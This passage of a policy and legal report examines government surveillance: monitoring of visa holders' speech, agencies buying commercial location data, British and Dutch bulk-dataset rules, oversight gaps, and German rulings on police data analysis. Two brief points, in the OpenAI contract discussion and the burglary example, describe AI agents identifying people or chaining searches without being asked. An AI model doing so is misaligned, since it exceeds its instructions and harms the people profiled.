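Rubio's wide discretion does not defeat the free speech claim either. Young accepted that Congress gave Rubio significant authority, but found that Rubio had used it to silence people. Armstrong had warned Rubio, in a memo about another student, that a court might find the student's conduct "inextricably tied to speech protected under the First Amendment".

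### When a warning makes people quieter

People who know about surveillance can adjust to it, but when officials monitor political speech, adjusting means saying less. In April 2025 the immigration service posted that "EVERYONE should be on notice" and that its social media vetting "never stops". In October the State Department called Bluesky, a platform popular with liberals, "a great place to research visa revocations". A secret programme might have caught more people unprepared, but people unaware of it would have kept posting.

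Publicity also lets a few arrests deter many people. The Tiger Team's work led to only 100 to 200 reports on protesters, and agents arrested only some of the people in them. Yet professors at Harvard, Northwestern and Brown testified that Khalil's arrest had frightened them.

The government was open about the threat but much less open about how to avoid it. It kept its method of finding people secret, and Armstrong had received no guidance on what counted as antisemitism. He testified that calling Israel an "apartheid state" could count as support for terrorism, although according to the State Department's website, criticism of Israel like that levelled at any other country is not antisemitic. People who know that officials are watching, but not which words will get them into trouble, have reason to avoid whole subjects. One student in the unions' complaint stopped posting about healthcare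 as well as Gaza.

Openness did help the people under review in one respect, by giving them evidence to use in court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the army's surveillance of civilian politics, much of it drawn from newspapers and public meetings, because the plaintiffs said its existence deterred them but didn't show a specific harm or threat. The professors and unions could point to public threats and to arrests that officials had celebrated online. The professors' trial then revealed information the government had not announced. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trial Evidence Reveals Concerted Effort to Deport Noncitizens for Their Political Speech* recounts how the court released the reports on five students, and the letters and memos that followed them, in January 2026.

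Publishing the criteria would be more useful than announcing the monitoring, because foreign students could speak freely about anything the criteria didn't cover. But if the criteria included lawful political opinions, a judge would have direct evidence that the government was selecting people by viewpoint.

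## Public and purchased datasets in intelligence work

Visa holders in the United States knew that officials might be reading their posts, but people seldom find out that an intelligence agency has bought their phone location data. Yet agencies in several countries face lighter rules when they use public or purchased data than when they intercept data or force a company to hand it over. The usual justification is that anyone could have read or bought the data, so the state learns only what a stranger could.

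American officials use the term "commercially available information" for data that anyone can buy. It differs somewhat from public information, because someone who posts a photograph publicly knows that strangers can see it, while someone whose phone sends its location to an advertising company has not published anything.

### From a phone app to an intelligence service

Much of the data comes from advertising. App makers often include code from other companies, which can send those companies a phone's location. Apps also sell advertising space in automatic auctions, and the companies invited to bid receive details about the phone and its user. Brokers collect this information and sell it.

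*Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface of how intelligence services use such data, describes how journalists obtained 3.6 billion location points covering millions of people, including soldiers, intelligence staff and senior officials. Even without names, location data usually identifies the owner of a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at a ministry.

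Some agencies copy the data onto their own computers, which Interface calls sovereign use. In mediated use, the data stays with a company, and the agency either searches it there or buys the company's finished report. At least three Hungarian services have used Webloc, a mediated tool, since 2022. Webloc uses advertising data to monitor hundreds of millions of people and is an add-on to Tangles, the social media software that ICE has bought.

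The American military also buys commercial data. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* recounts press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly paid for access to a database that gains over 100 billion records of internet traffic a day. In some cases the records included people's browsing history and the contents of their messages. The Defense Department acknowledges buying commercial data but has not revealed how much.

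### Buying what would otherwise need a warrant

An American overseer explained to Interface how government purchases of location data avoid the law. A phone company may give the government a customer's location only with a court order, but nothing stops it from passing the data to other private companies, which can sell it to brokers, who can sell it to the government.

In *Carpenter*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for a week of phone location records. Intelligence agencies read the ruling as applying when the government forces a company to produce records, but not when the company sells them.

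Agencies have differed in whether they buy location data or obtain it through the courts. In 2023 the director of the FBI testified that the Bureau had bought location data from internet advertising for a pilot project, but had stopped and now used a court-authorised process. Customs and Border Protection ran its own pilot with such data from 2019 to 2021. In 2023 an internal Homeland Security report found that several parts of the department, including ICE, had broken federal law in how they bought phone location data.

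The campaign group EPIC thinks that purchases of this kind defeat the purpose of existing laws. EPIC's *Join Comment Regarding OMB's Request for Information* points out that statutes on health and financial records let law enforcement see them only for permitted purposes or with a subpoena, court order or warrant. Congress evidently did not expect agencies to get round those limits by buying the records.

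The June 2026 ruling in *Chatrie* held that police conduct a search when they make Google hand over even two hours of location history. The ruling doesn't overturn the agencies' position that they can buy location data without a warrant, but it makes that position harder to defend. The majority relied on what such records reveal, and they reveal just as much when an agency buys them. The government also can't easily argue that phone users chose to share their locations with brokers. The majority rejected that argument even though Chatrie had turned on Google's location feature himself, and most people have never heard of the brokers who hold their data.

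In *Chatrie*, police compelled Google to hand over the records, and neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* involved a sale. Justice Gorsuch's view that the records were Chatrie's own papers, a kind of diary, might reach further than the majority's reasoning. If data from other apps is also the user's own, a broker is selling something that belongs to the user. It is far from certain that a court would agree, since a broker's files look much less like a diary.

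Congress could settle the matter. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies, including the Defense Department, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House of Representatives passed it in 2024 with votes from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in July 2026. Tech Justice Law and more than 130 other organisations have urged congressional leaders to close the gap in any renewal of Section 702, the law on intercepting foreigners' communications.

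A purchase ban modeled on the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would address location histories. It would do less about data that has never required a warrant, such as public posts and published lists, from which software can now infer many of the same facts.

### Rules the agencies apply to themselves

For now, American intelligence agencies follow a 2024 framework from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on commercially available information. Interface credits the United States with publishing such a framework, which few democracies have done. Agencies may still buy data that they would need a warrant to demand, but they must take more care with "sensitive" datasets.

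A dataset is sensitive if it contains a "substantial" volume of information that identifies Americans, or more than a trivial volume of information about Americans' activities that establishes a "pattern of life" over an extended period. Agencies must plan how to manage sensitive datasets until they dispose of them, and review whether to keep them.

Just Security objects that the framework does not even list location data as sensitive. Each agency decides what counts as a substantial volume and which of the suggested controls to use, such as limits on access or written justifications. *Chatrie* also exposed a weakness in the second test, which has agencies look for a pattern over an extended period, whereas the Supreme Court found two hours of location data revealing enough.

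The framework also depends on agencies' willingness to follow it. *Federal Acquisition of Commercially Available Information*, comments by the government watchdog POGO, reports that inspectors found Homeland Security had systemically failed to follow its own policies on buying technology. Courts cannot enforce executive orders, and a president can withdraw them at will. On 5 June 2026 President Trump rescinded his predecessor's memorandum on AI in national security, along with the safeguards that accompanied it. The new memorandum requires agencies to use AI consistently with civil liberties and privacy law but does not explain how. The administration planned to issue more detailed rules in September 2026.

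### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Under these laws, an AI company's contract became one of the few ways to restrict the analysis of purchased data. Anthropic's model, Claude, was running on the military's classified systems as part of a pilot programme. The contract prohibited Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to remove both restrictions so that it could put the model to "any lawful use". Anthropic refused, the department moved to exclude it from defence contracts, and Anthropic sued.

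Purchased data seems to have been central to the surveillance part of the government's dispute with Anthropic. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* quotes a New York Times report that the government specifically wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of "unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans", such as locations and web browsing.

The department's chief technology officer argued that the contract needed no further restriction, because the law and the department's own policies already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive argued that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble "this scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture" of anyone's life.

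Both statements can be true because the department does not count its purchases as mass domestic surveillance. If it did, the promise to obey the law would have given Anthropic much of what it wanted.

The department's position has a respectable argument behind it. Voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and if the military has to check its suppliers' terms before each lawful operation, those suppliers have a veto. Congress can ban the purchases if they are a problem. But it has had a bill before it for years, and voters can hardly press for the bill while the department does not disclose the scale of its purchases.

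The fear of domestic use has some historical basis. During the Vietnam War, about 1,500 army agents monitored civil rights and anti-war groups and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. The software Chen and colleagues tested could profile 100,000 people for less than $300,000.

In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". OpenAI said its deal banned mass domestic surveillance. Interface quotes a term that bars the military from intentionally using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". As written, the term covers the data over which Anthropic's talks reportedly failed.

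However, the word "intentionally" leaves some ambiguity, because an AI agent analyzing purchased data may name people without being asked, as Ko and colleagues' agents sometimes did.

The clause also protects only Americans, so it does not cover a British OpenAI customer whose location data is for sale. Privacy International's *What does it mean when Big Tech goes to war?* criticises AI companies for treating their non-American users as acceptable collateral.

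### Britain's lighter regime for low-privacy datasets

British law grades datasets by how much privacy the people in them can expect, and a dataset does not qualify for lighter rules merely because it is for sale.

Under Part 7 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the intelligence services need a warrant to keep and examine a bulk personal dataset, which is a large collection of personal data about people who are mostly of no interest to them. A government minister issues the warrant and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a senior judge, approves it. Originally, the same procedure applied to published registers and confidential records.

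The Home Office wanted a quicker process for harmless datasets. Lord Anderson supported a "light-touch" regime in his *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2023), provided that a Judicial Commissioner approved the authorisations. Parliament created the regime, Part 7A, through the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*, and it came into force on 14 October 2024.

*Bulk personal dataset authorisations* (2024), the text of Part 7A, applies lighter rules to a dataset if its nature is such that the people in it "could have no, or only a low, reasonable expectation of privacy" in the data. Officials must consider all the circumstances, particularly the nature of the data and how far people made it public themselves or agreed to its publication. The lighter rules are also more likely to apply if a responsible publisher released the data or if it is already in circulation.

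| Part of the Act | Datasets covered | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Part 7 | Those a service keeps itself, with more than a low expectation of privacy | A minister issues a warrant and a Judicial Commissioner approves it |
| Part 7A | Those with a low or no expectation of privacy | The head of the service, or a delegate, authorises and a Judicial Commissioner approves, except in urgent cases or where an approved category already covers the dataset |
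| Part 7B | Those that stay on another organisation's systems and are not generally available | A minister issues a warrant and a Judicial Commissioner approves it |

App users' location histories ought to fail the Part 7A test because they are sensitive and hardly any of the users chose to publish them. This gives the British rules an advantage over the American ones, which let an agency buy the same data without outside approval. But the British rules cover only what the services do with a dataset once they have it or can search it, and Interface notes that they give no guidance on acquiring it.

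A Part 7A authorisation lasts twelve months. The services must keep records of their applications and authorisations, and the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees them, has full access to their premises, documents and systems. If a dataset thought to be harmless turns out to contain sensitive material, the service must delete the dataset, remove that material or get a full Part 7 authorisation. The regime covers only MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, according to its code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025).

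Part 7B is harder to supervise. The Commissioner's office has warned that auditing searches on another organisation's computers may be technically impossible. It may also be undesirable, because the services do not want to leave a trail showing whom they are interested in. In the government's view, Part 7B does not apply if an employee of the company examines the data and reports back. Interface sees a potential loophole in this. The exception is based on a human employee examining the data, and it is unclear whether a service would need a warrant to ask the company's AI agent instead, which could search everything the company holds and reply in a paragraph.

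### What the British services do with AI

Few people outside the intelligence agencies know how they use AI on these datasets. Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, spent a year trying to find out. Nobody can use freedom of information law to get answers from the agencies, so the group's researchers relied on public statements, what police forces and foreign agencies do, and what the available tools can do.

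Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026, concludes that the British agencies are probably using AI to summarise and translate material, find key information in large collections, assess sentiment and profile people. The best direct evidence is from 2024, when the heads of MI6 and the CIA described using AI for tasks ranging from summarising to finding important information in large amounts of data, but this does not show that either agency profiles the public.

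The group's legal findings are firmer because they come from published law. The agencies can claim exemptions from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. Privacy International's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* adds that the Investigatory Powers Act has significant gaps, partly because AI systems can learn and retain so much of the information they process. For example, a service has a duty to remove sensitive material from a Part 7A dataset, but if it has already trained a model on the dataset, deleting the records may not delete what the model learned from them.

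Officials see training as relatively harmless. According to Anderson's review, services building a model use the structure of a whole dataset and do not look up individuals in it. But the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office has refused to accept that training automatically means a low expectation of privacy. It considers the intended use, and said that training "might actually suggest the contrary", depending on the model's purpose.

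### What the overseers can see

Interface examined whether the bodies that supervise intelligence services can keep track of data purchases. It sent a questionnaire to members of a network of oversight bodies and received ten detailed written replies. In May 2025 it held a workshop at the Council of Europe for representatives of twelve bodies from eleven countries, including the United States and Canada. Participants gave their own views, on condition that neither they nor their institutions would be named.

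| What the delegations were asked about purchased data | Delegations answering yes |
|---|---|
| Does the service have to tell you about new contracts? | 1 |
| Can you delay or stop a contract? | 0 |
| Have you investigated the policies or laws on acquiring it? | 8 |
| Can you see the logs of how a service processed it? | 9 |
| Can you order a service to delete it? | 2 |
| Have you inspected how services share it with other agencies? | 0 |

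Half the delegations said that at least some purchases needed prior authorisation. When Interface asked at the workshop whether the authorisation had to come from someone independent of the government, only two countries said yes.

One delegation had no software to analyse logs, although access to logs looks like the best result in the table. Another had a legal right to such software, but the overseers found the version the agency provided inadequate. Six delegations lacked complete information about the data that intelligence services passed to private companies for processing.

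The countries in the study have some of the most developed oversight in the world, so results elsewhere are probably worse. But an inspector can discover a contract without being notified of it, and some delegations doubted that reading every contract was worth the time. The study also cannot show how much data the services buy, since most of the oversight bodies may not report it publicly.

Criticism from oversight bodies has had some effect. Norway's oversight committee concluded that the country's intelligence service had no proper legal basis for buying metadata from companies. The defence ministry responded that it now applies the procedures for openly available information to these purchases. This settles which procedures apply, but it assumes that data for sale is like openly available data, which is the point in dispute.

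Researchers working for the German parliament could not find a clear legal basis for intelligence services to buy advertising databases. They reasoned that a broker's willingness to sell does not make the purchase less intrusive, because the broker took no part in the communications from which the data came.

In the Netherlands, the oversight body CTIVD argued that the sensitivity of a bulk dataset depends on its contents, not on how a service obtained it. A temporary regulation now requires the Dutch services to assess every bulk dataset and assign it to one of three access levels. At the strictest level, specialists and approved investigators can use the data only for a particular investigation, and the service must consider every twelve months whether to delete it.

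### Can privacy be judged one dataset at a time?

The American framework, the British test and the Dutch grades all require officials to judge how private a dataset is. This works well for a telephone directory. It lets Judicial Commissioners spend their time on bank records instead of published registers, and officials can decide knowing little except what the dataset contains.

Suppose, though, that a British service holds three published datasets containing charity run results, petition signatures and reviews of local businesses. Everyone in them knew strangers could read their entries, so each dataset would probably qualify for the lighter regime. One woman ran twice for a kidney charity, signed a petition to keep a dialysis unit open and praised a café for being close to the hospital. Software that analyses all three datasets together may infer that she has kidney disease.

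She never published this information, and none of the datasets contains it. Officials could have answered the statutory question correctly three times without anyone considering it. It is also unclear whether the service would have to act on its discovery, since the duty to delete or reauthorise concerns sensitive information found within a dataset. The conclusion may also be wrong, since the patient could be her father.

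Intelligence services were combining datasets long before language models. According to Just Security, the older tools mostly needed the datasets to share a detail such as a name or telephone number. A language model can link records by what people write and how they write it, as in the experiments that matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles. Officials may therefore have graded a dataset as harmless because it had no names, even though a newer model can work out who the people in it are.

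An analyst can also start with a trait, such as being likely to join a protest against immigration raids, and ask the software for everyone who has it. The software can produce that list by combining datasets, even if no single dataset contains it.

Combining datasets also compounds errors. If software links records correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all the links in a profile that depends on four of them will be correct only about 81% of the time. Purchased data may also be inaccurate before anyone links it. Analysts may hesitate to overrule the software's results because they are likely to be blamed more for missing a real threat than for following a false lead.

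Assessing every combination of datasets in advance soon becomes impractical as datasets are added. Ten datasets can be combined in 1,013 ways, counting every group of two or more, which is too many for a Judicial Commissioner to consider individually. An eleventh dataset would roughly double the total.

The British test allows some consideration of the problem. Officials must consider "all the circumstances", and the Commissioner's office already treats the intended use of a dataset as relevant. A Judicial Commissioner could reasonably ask which other datasets analysts will search alongside a new one. Asking this is harder when an authorisation covers a whole category, because the service can add datasets that fit the category without going back for approval.

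CETaS, a security research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, used interviews and focus groups with officials and legal experts to develop a broader way to judge how far automated analysis intrudes on privacy (CETaS, 2023). The dataset is only one of six factors, along with the results, how far humans inspect the data, the design of the tool, how the agency manages the data, and the time and resources involved. In the case of the woman with the kidney charity, the results would raise the assessed level of intrusion even though the datasets did not.

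Five delegations told Interface that their services must reconsider whether using a dataset is proportionate if they significantly change it or derive substantial new information from it, while four said they had no such legal duty. In the five countries, the duty would apply to the conclusion about the woman's health if it counts as substantial. But software that draws thousands of conclusions an hour would trigger the duty constantly, and overseers could not enforce it unless the services logged what the software inferred as well as what their analysts typed.

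## The German Constitutional Court on police data analysis

Under the American, British and Dutch rules on bulk data, officials mostly judge a dataset by its contents. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court also considers what the police do with the data. In 2023 it held that police can intrude on people more by analyzing lawfully held records with software than they did by collecting them.

The right at issue is informational self-determination, roughly a person's right to decide how others use information about them. The judges derived it in 1983 from broader guarantees in the Basic Law, the German constitution. The state may interfere with this right if a clear statute allows it and the intrusion is proportionate to its purpose, so the outcome of a case depends heavily on how serious the judges think the intrusion is.

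### Public pages and passing cars

In 2008 the Federal Constitutional Court reviewed a law that let the domestic intelligence agency of North Rhine-Westphalia hack into computers and secretly observe the internet. The judgment is best known for its limits on hacking, but the judges also held that the state generally does not interfere with anyone's rights when it only reads what is public, for example by opening a website, joining a mailing list that accepts everybody or following an open chatroom.

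The court made an exception for officials who deliberately compile what they find, store it and perhaps evaluate it with other data. If this creates a particular danger to someone's personality, meaning roughly their freedom to live and present themselves as they choose, it is an interference and needs a basis in statute. An agent would therefore be free to read one post by the campaigner against the arms factory, but would probably need a statutory basis to compile ten years of her posts into a profile. As in the Dutch test, it makes no difference whether she knows.

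The judges found that a state agent does not interfere with people's rights merely by using a false identity in an online forum. People there cannot check who the others are, so they usually cannot count on none of them being a state agent. An agent interferes with their rights only by exploiting trust that deserves protection to get personal data.

Ten years later the Court considered the Bavarian police's use of hidden number-plate readers. These recorded each passing plate with the place, time and direction of travel, and compared it with a list of wanted plates. If there was no match, the system deleted the record at once. A driver with homes in Bavaria and Austria sued because the readers might record his car. The lower courts thought that recording his plate did not interfere with his rights if the system deleted it immediately, and the Constitutional Court had said much the same in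 2008.

The Federal Constitutional Court abandoned that view, by five votes to two, in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018). It reasoned that the police have a specific interest in every plate, because a check that skipped most cars would be useless. Each driver may carry on only if the police list contains nothing about them. The court treated recording a plate and comparing it with the list as separate interferences. It distinguished speed cameras, which record personal data only when somebody breaks the limit.

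Secrecy and visibility both affected how serious the court found the interference. The judges considered it less serious because anybody can see a number plate, and because the comparison took seconds and left no trace for most people. But the readers were hidden and checked huge numbers of people who had given the police no reason to check them, and the judges concluded that the interference was considerable. They held that police needed a specific reason to set up the readers, and could do so only to protect something important, such as life, liberty or valuable property. The court found parts of the Bavarian law unconstitutional, partly because it did not require officers to record why they had set up a reader.

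Unlike the British judges in *Bridges*, the German judges gave weight to the number of people checked and thought such checks affect free society as a whole.

### Hesse's police platform

The state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis system made by the American company Palantir, in 2017 and ran it as hessenDATA. In 2018 Hesse became the first German state to pass a law specifically for such a system. Hamburg passed a nearly identical law in 2019 but never used it. The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment on both laws, *Automated data analysis* (16 February 2023), describes how the Hessian platform worked.

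The platform automatically copied data from three police databases and updated the copies regularly. One of them, the case management system, held complaints, investigation reports and accident reports, including the names of witnesses and of people who had called the police. Officers could also analyse phone records, data from seized phones and messages between police stations. With a court order, they could add data from social networks, although the platform had no direct connection to the internet. Some 2,099 people had access, and they used it in about 14,000 cases a year.

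In about 2,000 of those cases, officers were trying to avert a danger that already existed. The other 12,000 or so were precautionary, meant to prevent serious crimes of a kind listed in the law. The ruling covers only the precautionary power, because the complainants had not made a detailed enough case against the rest. For the same reason, the judges did not decide whether the laws had adequate safeguards for AI.

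### Two intrusions in one search

The first intrusion comes from using data beyond the reason police had for collecting it. Suppose a woman gives officers her phone number after witnessing a car crash, and another officer later uses it in a burglary inquiry. German law restricts such reuse under a principle called purpose limitation. The same authority may generally reuse data for the same task and to protect the same kind of interest. Reuse for a new purpose depends on whether police could lawfully collect the data again today for that purpose by equally intrusive means. Stricter limits apply to data from bugged homes and hacked computers.

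The second intrusion comes from the new information the software produces. It can link records that nobody had connected, generate assumptions about people based on those around them, and produce something close to a full profile. The judges pointed out that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the searching and linking by hand, which limited how much they could learn. They accepted that the police may legitimately want to overcome those limits, but thought the people in the files then need more protection than purpose limitation can give.

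Justice Alito had made a similar point in *Jones*, and the German judges built it into a legal test. If automated analysis reveals no more about people's lives than the police could realistically have found out without it, even if more slowly, purpose limitation alone may be enough. The test depends on what the police could have done in practice, whereas the American justices in *Knotts* asked only what a police car could have seen.

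### What makes an analysis more or less serious

An analysis that goes beyond this is an additional interference, and how serious it is depends mainly on the kinds and amount of data and on the method. The table gives the main factors the judges listed.

| Factor | Less serious | More serious |
|---|---|---|
| People in the data | Suspects and their close contacts | Witnesses, victims and bystanders too |
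| Source | The police force's own files | Other authorities, social networks or a live internet connection |
| How data enters the platform | An officer adds files for each case | The platform copies whole databases automatically |
| Access | A few trained staff | Many users |
| Starting point | A name or number from the inquiry | A search for anything statistically unusual |
| Steps | A few fixed comparisons | Repeated linking without a human decision |
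| Result | A match, or a dangerous place | A rating of how dangerous a person is |
| System | A fixed program whose workings people can check | One that learns and changes its own criteria |

The judges were especially wary of self-learning systems, because it can become hard to check how such a system reached a result. The system may also pick up a discriminatory pattern and apply it without anybody noticing.

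Covert measures generally count as more serious intrusions. People also seldom learn that software has analysed their data, so they rarely sue, and judges get few chances to clarify vague rules case by case. The ruling therefore requires authorities to write down and publish the general criteria they apply when a statute leaves details to them. The public then knows what kind of analysis the authorities use, but suspects are not alerted to particular searches.

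The more serious the analysis, the stronger the reason the police need for it.

| Seriousness of the analysis | What the police need |
|---|---|
| Serious | An identifiable danger to something of the highest importance, such as life, bodily safety, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less serious | Either an identifiable danger to something of considerable importance, or a threat to something of the highest importance that is not yet identifiable |
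| No more revealing than manual work | Compliance with purpose limitation, and some specific reason for the search |

A danger is identifiable if specific facts show what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time. The facts must also point to particular people, known well enough that the police can aim the measure mostly at them. General experience of how criminals behave is not enough. German police must meet this standard for most covert measures that reach deep into private life, and a seriously intrusive analysis of ordinary records must meet it too. The Federal Constitutional Court (2020) had already required an identifiable danger for extended use of a counter-terrorism database to avert threats.

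### Why both laws failed

Both laws let the police analyse almost any stored data by almost any method before there was an identifiable danger. They required only a "justified individual case" and the aim of preventing a listed crime. The list included some preparatory offences, which people can commit before anyone is in danger.

Hesse's interior ministry said its officers were more careful than the law required. They started from a crime that had already happened, or that facts led them to suspect, and asked whether more of the same kind were likely. They also left phone records and other data from particularly intrusive measures out of precautionary searches. The judges accepted that these limits would narrow the power, but the law contained none of them. The judges also learned that the police assumed further crimes would follow in whole fields of crime, without looking closely at the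 case, and routinely treated all data on the platform as suitable for every search.

The two states also argued that the technology could not do everything the laws allowed. The judges replied that how serious a power is depends on what the law permits, even if the police would need future technology to use it fully. Judge Lewis in Alabama took the opposite approach when he refused to speculate about what Flock's network might one day do. A constitutional court reviewing a statute can look ahead more easily than a trial judge ruling on one search, but the German approach also means that weak police software does not make a vague law acceptable.

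The judges struck down the precautionary power in Hamburg. They let Hesse keep its version until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions. Officers had to give written reasons each time they used the power. They also had to suspect, on specific facts, that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, and expect similar crimes that would endanger life, bodily safety or the state.

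### One burglary search under two laws

Suppose burglars have broken into three houses in a Hessian town in two weeks, always through the back door while the owners were away. A neighbour saw a grey van. The police do not know who the burglars are but expect a fourth break-in.

Under a narrow law, officers may search only the state police's own burglary files, and only entries about burglary suspects. They may search only with details from the current inquiry, and the software may only list matches. An officer enters the town, the back door and the grey van, and gets four old cases with the names of two suspects. A detective could have found the same cases in the files in a week or so. The police gathered the old data to prosecute burglaries and now want to use it to prevent one, so the purpose is new but the crime is equally serious. If the entries give them a concrete lead, meeting the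 rules on purpose limitation would probably be enough to justify the search.

Under a broad law like the old one in Hesse, the software can also use the whole case management system and records of phones that connected to nearby masts. A federal official told the Court that a single mast query yields about 100,000 pieces of data, so three would yield about 300,000. An officer asks the software for anything unusual, and it finds that one phone was near all three houses. The phone belongs to a district nurse with patients in all three streets. The software traces it to her through her report of a car accident last year, finds that her cousin has a conviction for theft, and gives her a high risk score.

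The police could not use the broad power for this inquiry. An analysis this serious needs an identifiable danger to something of the highest importance, and ordinary property does not qualify. The danger is also not identifiable, because the facts do not yet point to particular people. The position would be different if new evidence suggested that a known group was about to attack people in their homes.

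A legislature can choose a design between these two. To limit the method more, it could keep the case management system in the platform but let officers search it only for a name or number already in the inquiry. To limit the data more, it could include only data on suspected burglars and let the software look for patterns among them. The judges described both kinds of limit but did not say how far a stricter limit on one makes up for a looser limit on the other. If police may use the power before there is an identifiable danger, the statute itself must set basic limits on both and expressly rule out self-learning systems.

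AI agents make it harder to write a legal limit on how police analyze data. An officer might give an agent only "grey van" and "back door", and the agent might look up owners, then their relatives, then their phones, without further instruction. The judges anticipated part of this problem when they treated a search as less serious if the program can take only a limited number of steps without a human decision. A ban on self-learning systems might not cover such an agent, because many language models do not change while people use them. A legislature that wanted to exclude agents would do better to limit the number of steps as well.

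### What the police side argues

Hesse's government had a good argument for the platform, since information about a planned attack may be scattered across separate systems, each with its own rules and users. The government cited the NSU, a neo-Nazi group whose murders across Germany had exposed serious problems in how police shared information. It also argued that officers working under time pressure cannot search the growing mass of digital evidence by ordinary means. The judges accepted that the software served a legitimate purpose and that no less intrusive method would work as well.

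The threshold can also look circular. Police want the software partly to discover unknown dangers, but for its most powerful uses they must already have facts pointing to a particular danger and particular people. The judges acknowledged that an open search is more likely to turn up signs of danger when the police have little to go on. They still ruled out searching large amounts of personal data for unknown patterns unless there is a specific reason for the search or the law limits the method. This will occasionally mean missing a crime that an open search would have revealed, but under the opposite rule, every search could include everyone who had ever reported a theft.

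Hesse's ministry saw less of a problem in that because, from a police point of view, it considered anyone about whom officers had recorded something to be involved. It added that one could never rule out that a given entry would help prevent a crime. Both statements are true in a sense, but if they settled the question, purpose limitation would no longer restrict anything.

### Whether the thresholds restrict anyone

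It is hard to tell how far the thresholds change what police do. Police in Hesse ran more than 30 precautionary searches a day before the ruling, and officers largely judged for themselves whether each one was justified. The law required labels showing where data came from, but everyone at the hearing agreed that the police were not attaching them. Without labels, the software cannot distinguish a witness statement from information obtained by a wiretap.

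The ruling also left the power to avert an existing danger untouched, so an officer who can no longer run a precautionary search may be tempted to describe the same situation as a danger. The judges wanted written reasons for including particular datasets and allowed data protection officers to check random samples. If these officers checked one case in a hundred at the old rate of use, they would look at about 140 cases a year. That might deter careless searches, provided the written reasons are specific to each case and not copied from the last one.

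Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) argue in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* ("a new operating system for the state") that the software removes bureaucratic friction that had served as a check on the police. An officer who wanted a file from another department had to explain why, and somebody could refuse. A threshold in the statute does not bring back the person who could refuse. Hesse blamed the separation of systems for missed crimes, but a legislature could link the systems and still require a second officer to approve each search.

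Court review is also slow. Hesse's law was in force for more than four years before the Court ruled on it. Kurz (2026), in *Wer verteidigt unsere Grundrechte?* ("who defends our fundamental rights?"), interviews Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at the civil liberties group GFF, about what it takes to bring such cases to the Court.

### New laws in the states

Governments could read the judgment as permission for automated analysis. On the day it came out, Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, stressed that such analysis was possible in principle and announced a legal basis for Bavaria's planned system, VeRA, as Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports. Three months later, the DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), a resolution by Germany's data protection authorities, called for police and intelligence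 services to observe the constitutional requirements.

*Neues Spiel, neues Glück* ("new game, new luck"; Bäuerle 2026) reports that Hesse and Hamburg revised their laws and that a wave of similar legislation followed elsewhere. Hesse replaced its provision in the summer of 2023. Bavaria added the power to its police act in 2024, and Baden-Württemberg did so in November 2025, after its police had signed a contract for Palantir's software. By September 2026, two of the laws passed since the judgment faced constitutional complaints.

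Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* ("the analysis forgets nothing"), think the choice of datasets is the best way to control how far an analysis intrudes. The judges gave legislatures this choice, and Bergemann and Kinz find it hard to understand why they use it so little. The criticism carries weight because excluding a database is the easiest limit to check. An inspector can see whether the witness files are on the platform, but would have to reconstruct what the software did to judge whether an officer's search was open or closed.

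Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* ("unconstitutional super-database"), objects to an earlier stage of surveillance, the storage of data. He argues that merging data on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into a permanent pool is a serious interference even before anybody runs an analysis, and that the laws are unconstitutional because they set no storage periods or thresholds for it. The states can reply that the pool only copies records the police already hold, and Hesse said its regular updates carried over deletions. But copying a victim's statement from one station's files to a platform that hundreds of officers can search lets more people find it.

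The German state laws now overlap with European ones. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* ("the new DNA of police law"), notes that police data analysis tools usually count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, and that many of the constitutional limits remain undecided.

### The federal plans

The federal government wants similar powers for the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, and for the Federal Police, who guard borders and railways. It also wants to let officials use a picture of an unknown suspect to search public web pages for other photographs of the same person. The plans would give the federal migration office new search powers as well.

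The Bundestag, the lower house of the federal parliament, first debated the bills on 9 July 2026. *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket* (Baack, 2026) reports that campaigners had gathered more than 167,000 signatures against them. The same week, the Bundestag passed a separate law allowing the Federal Police to use live facial recognition, according to *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (taz, 2026).

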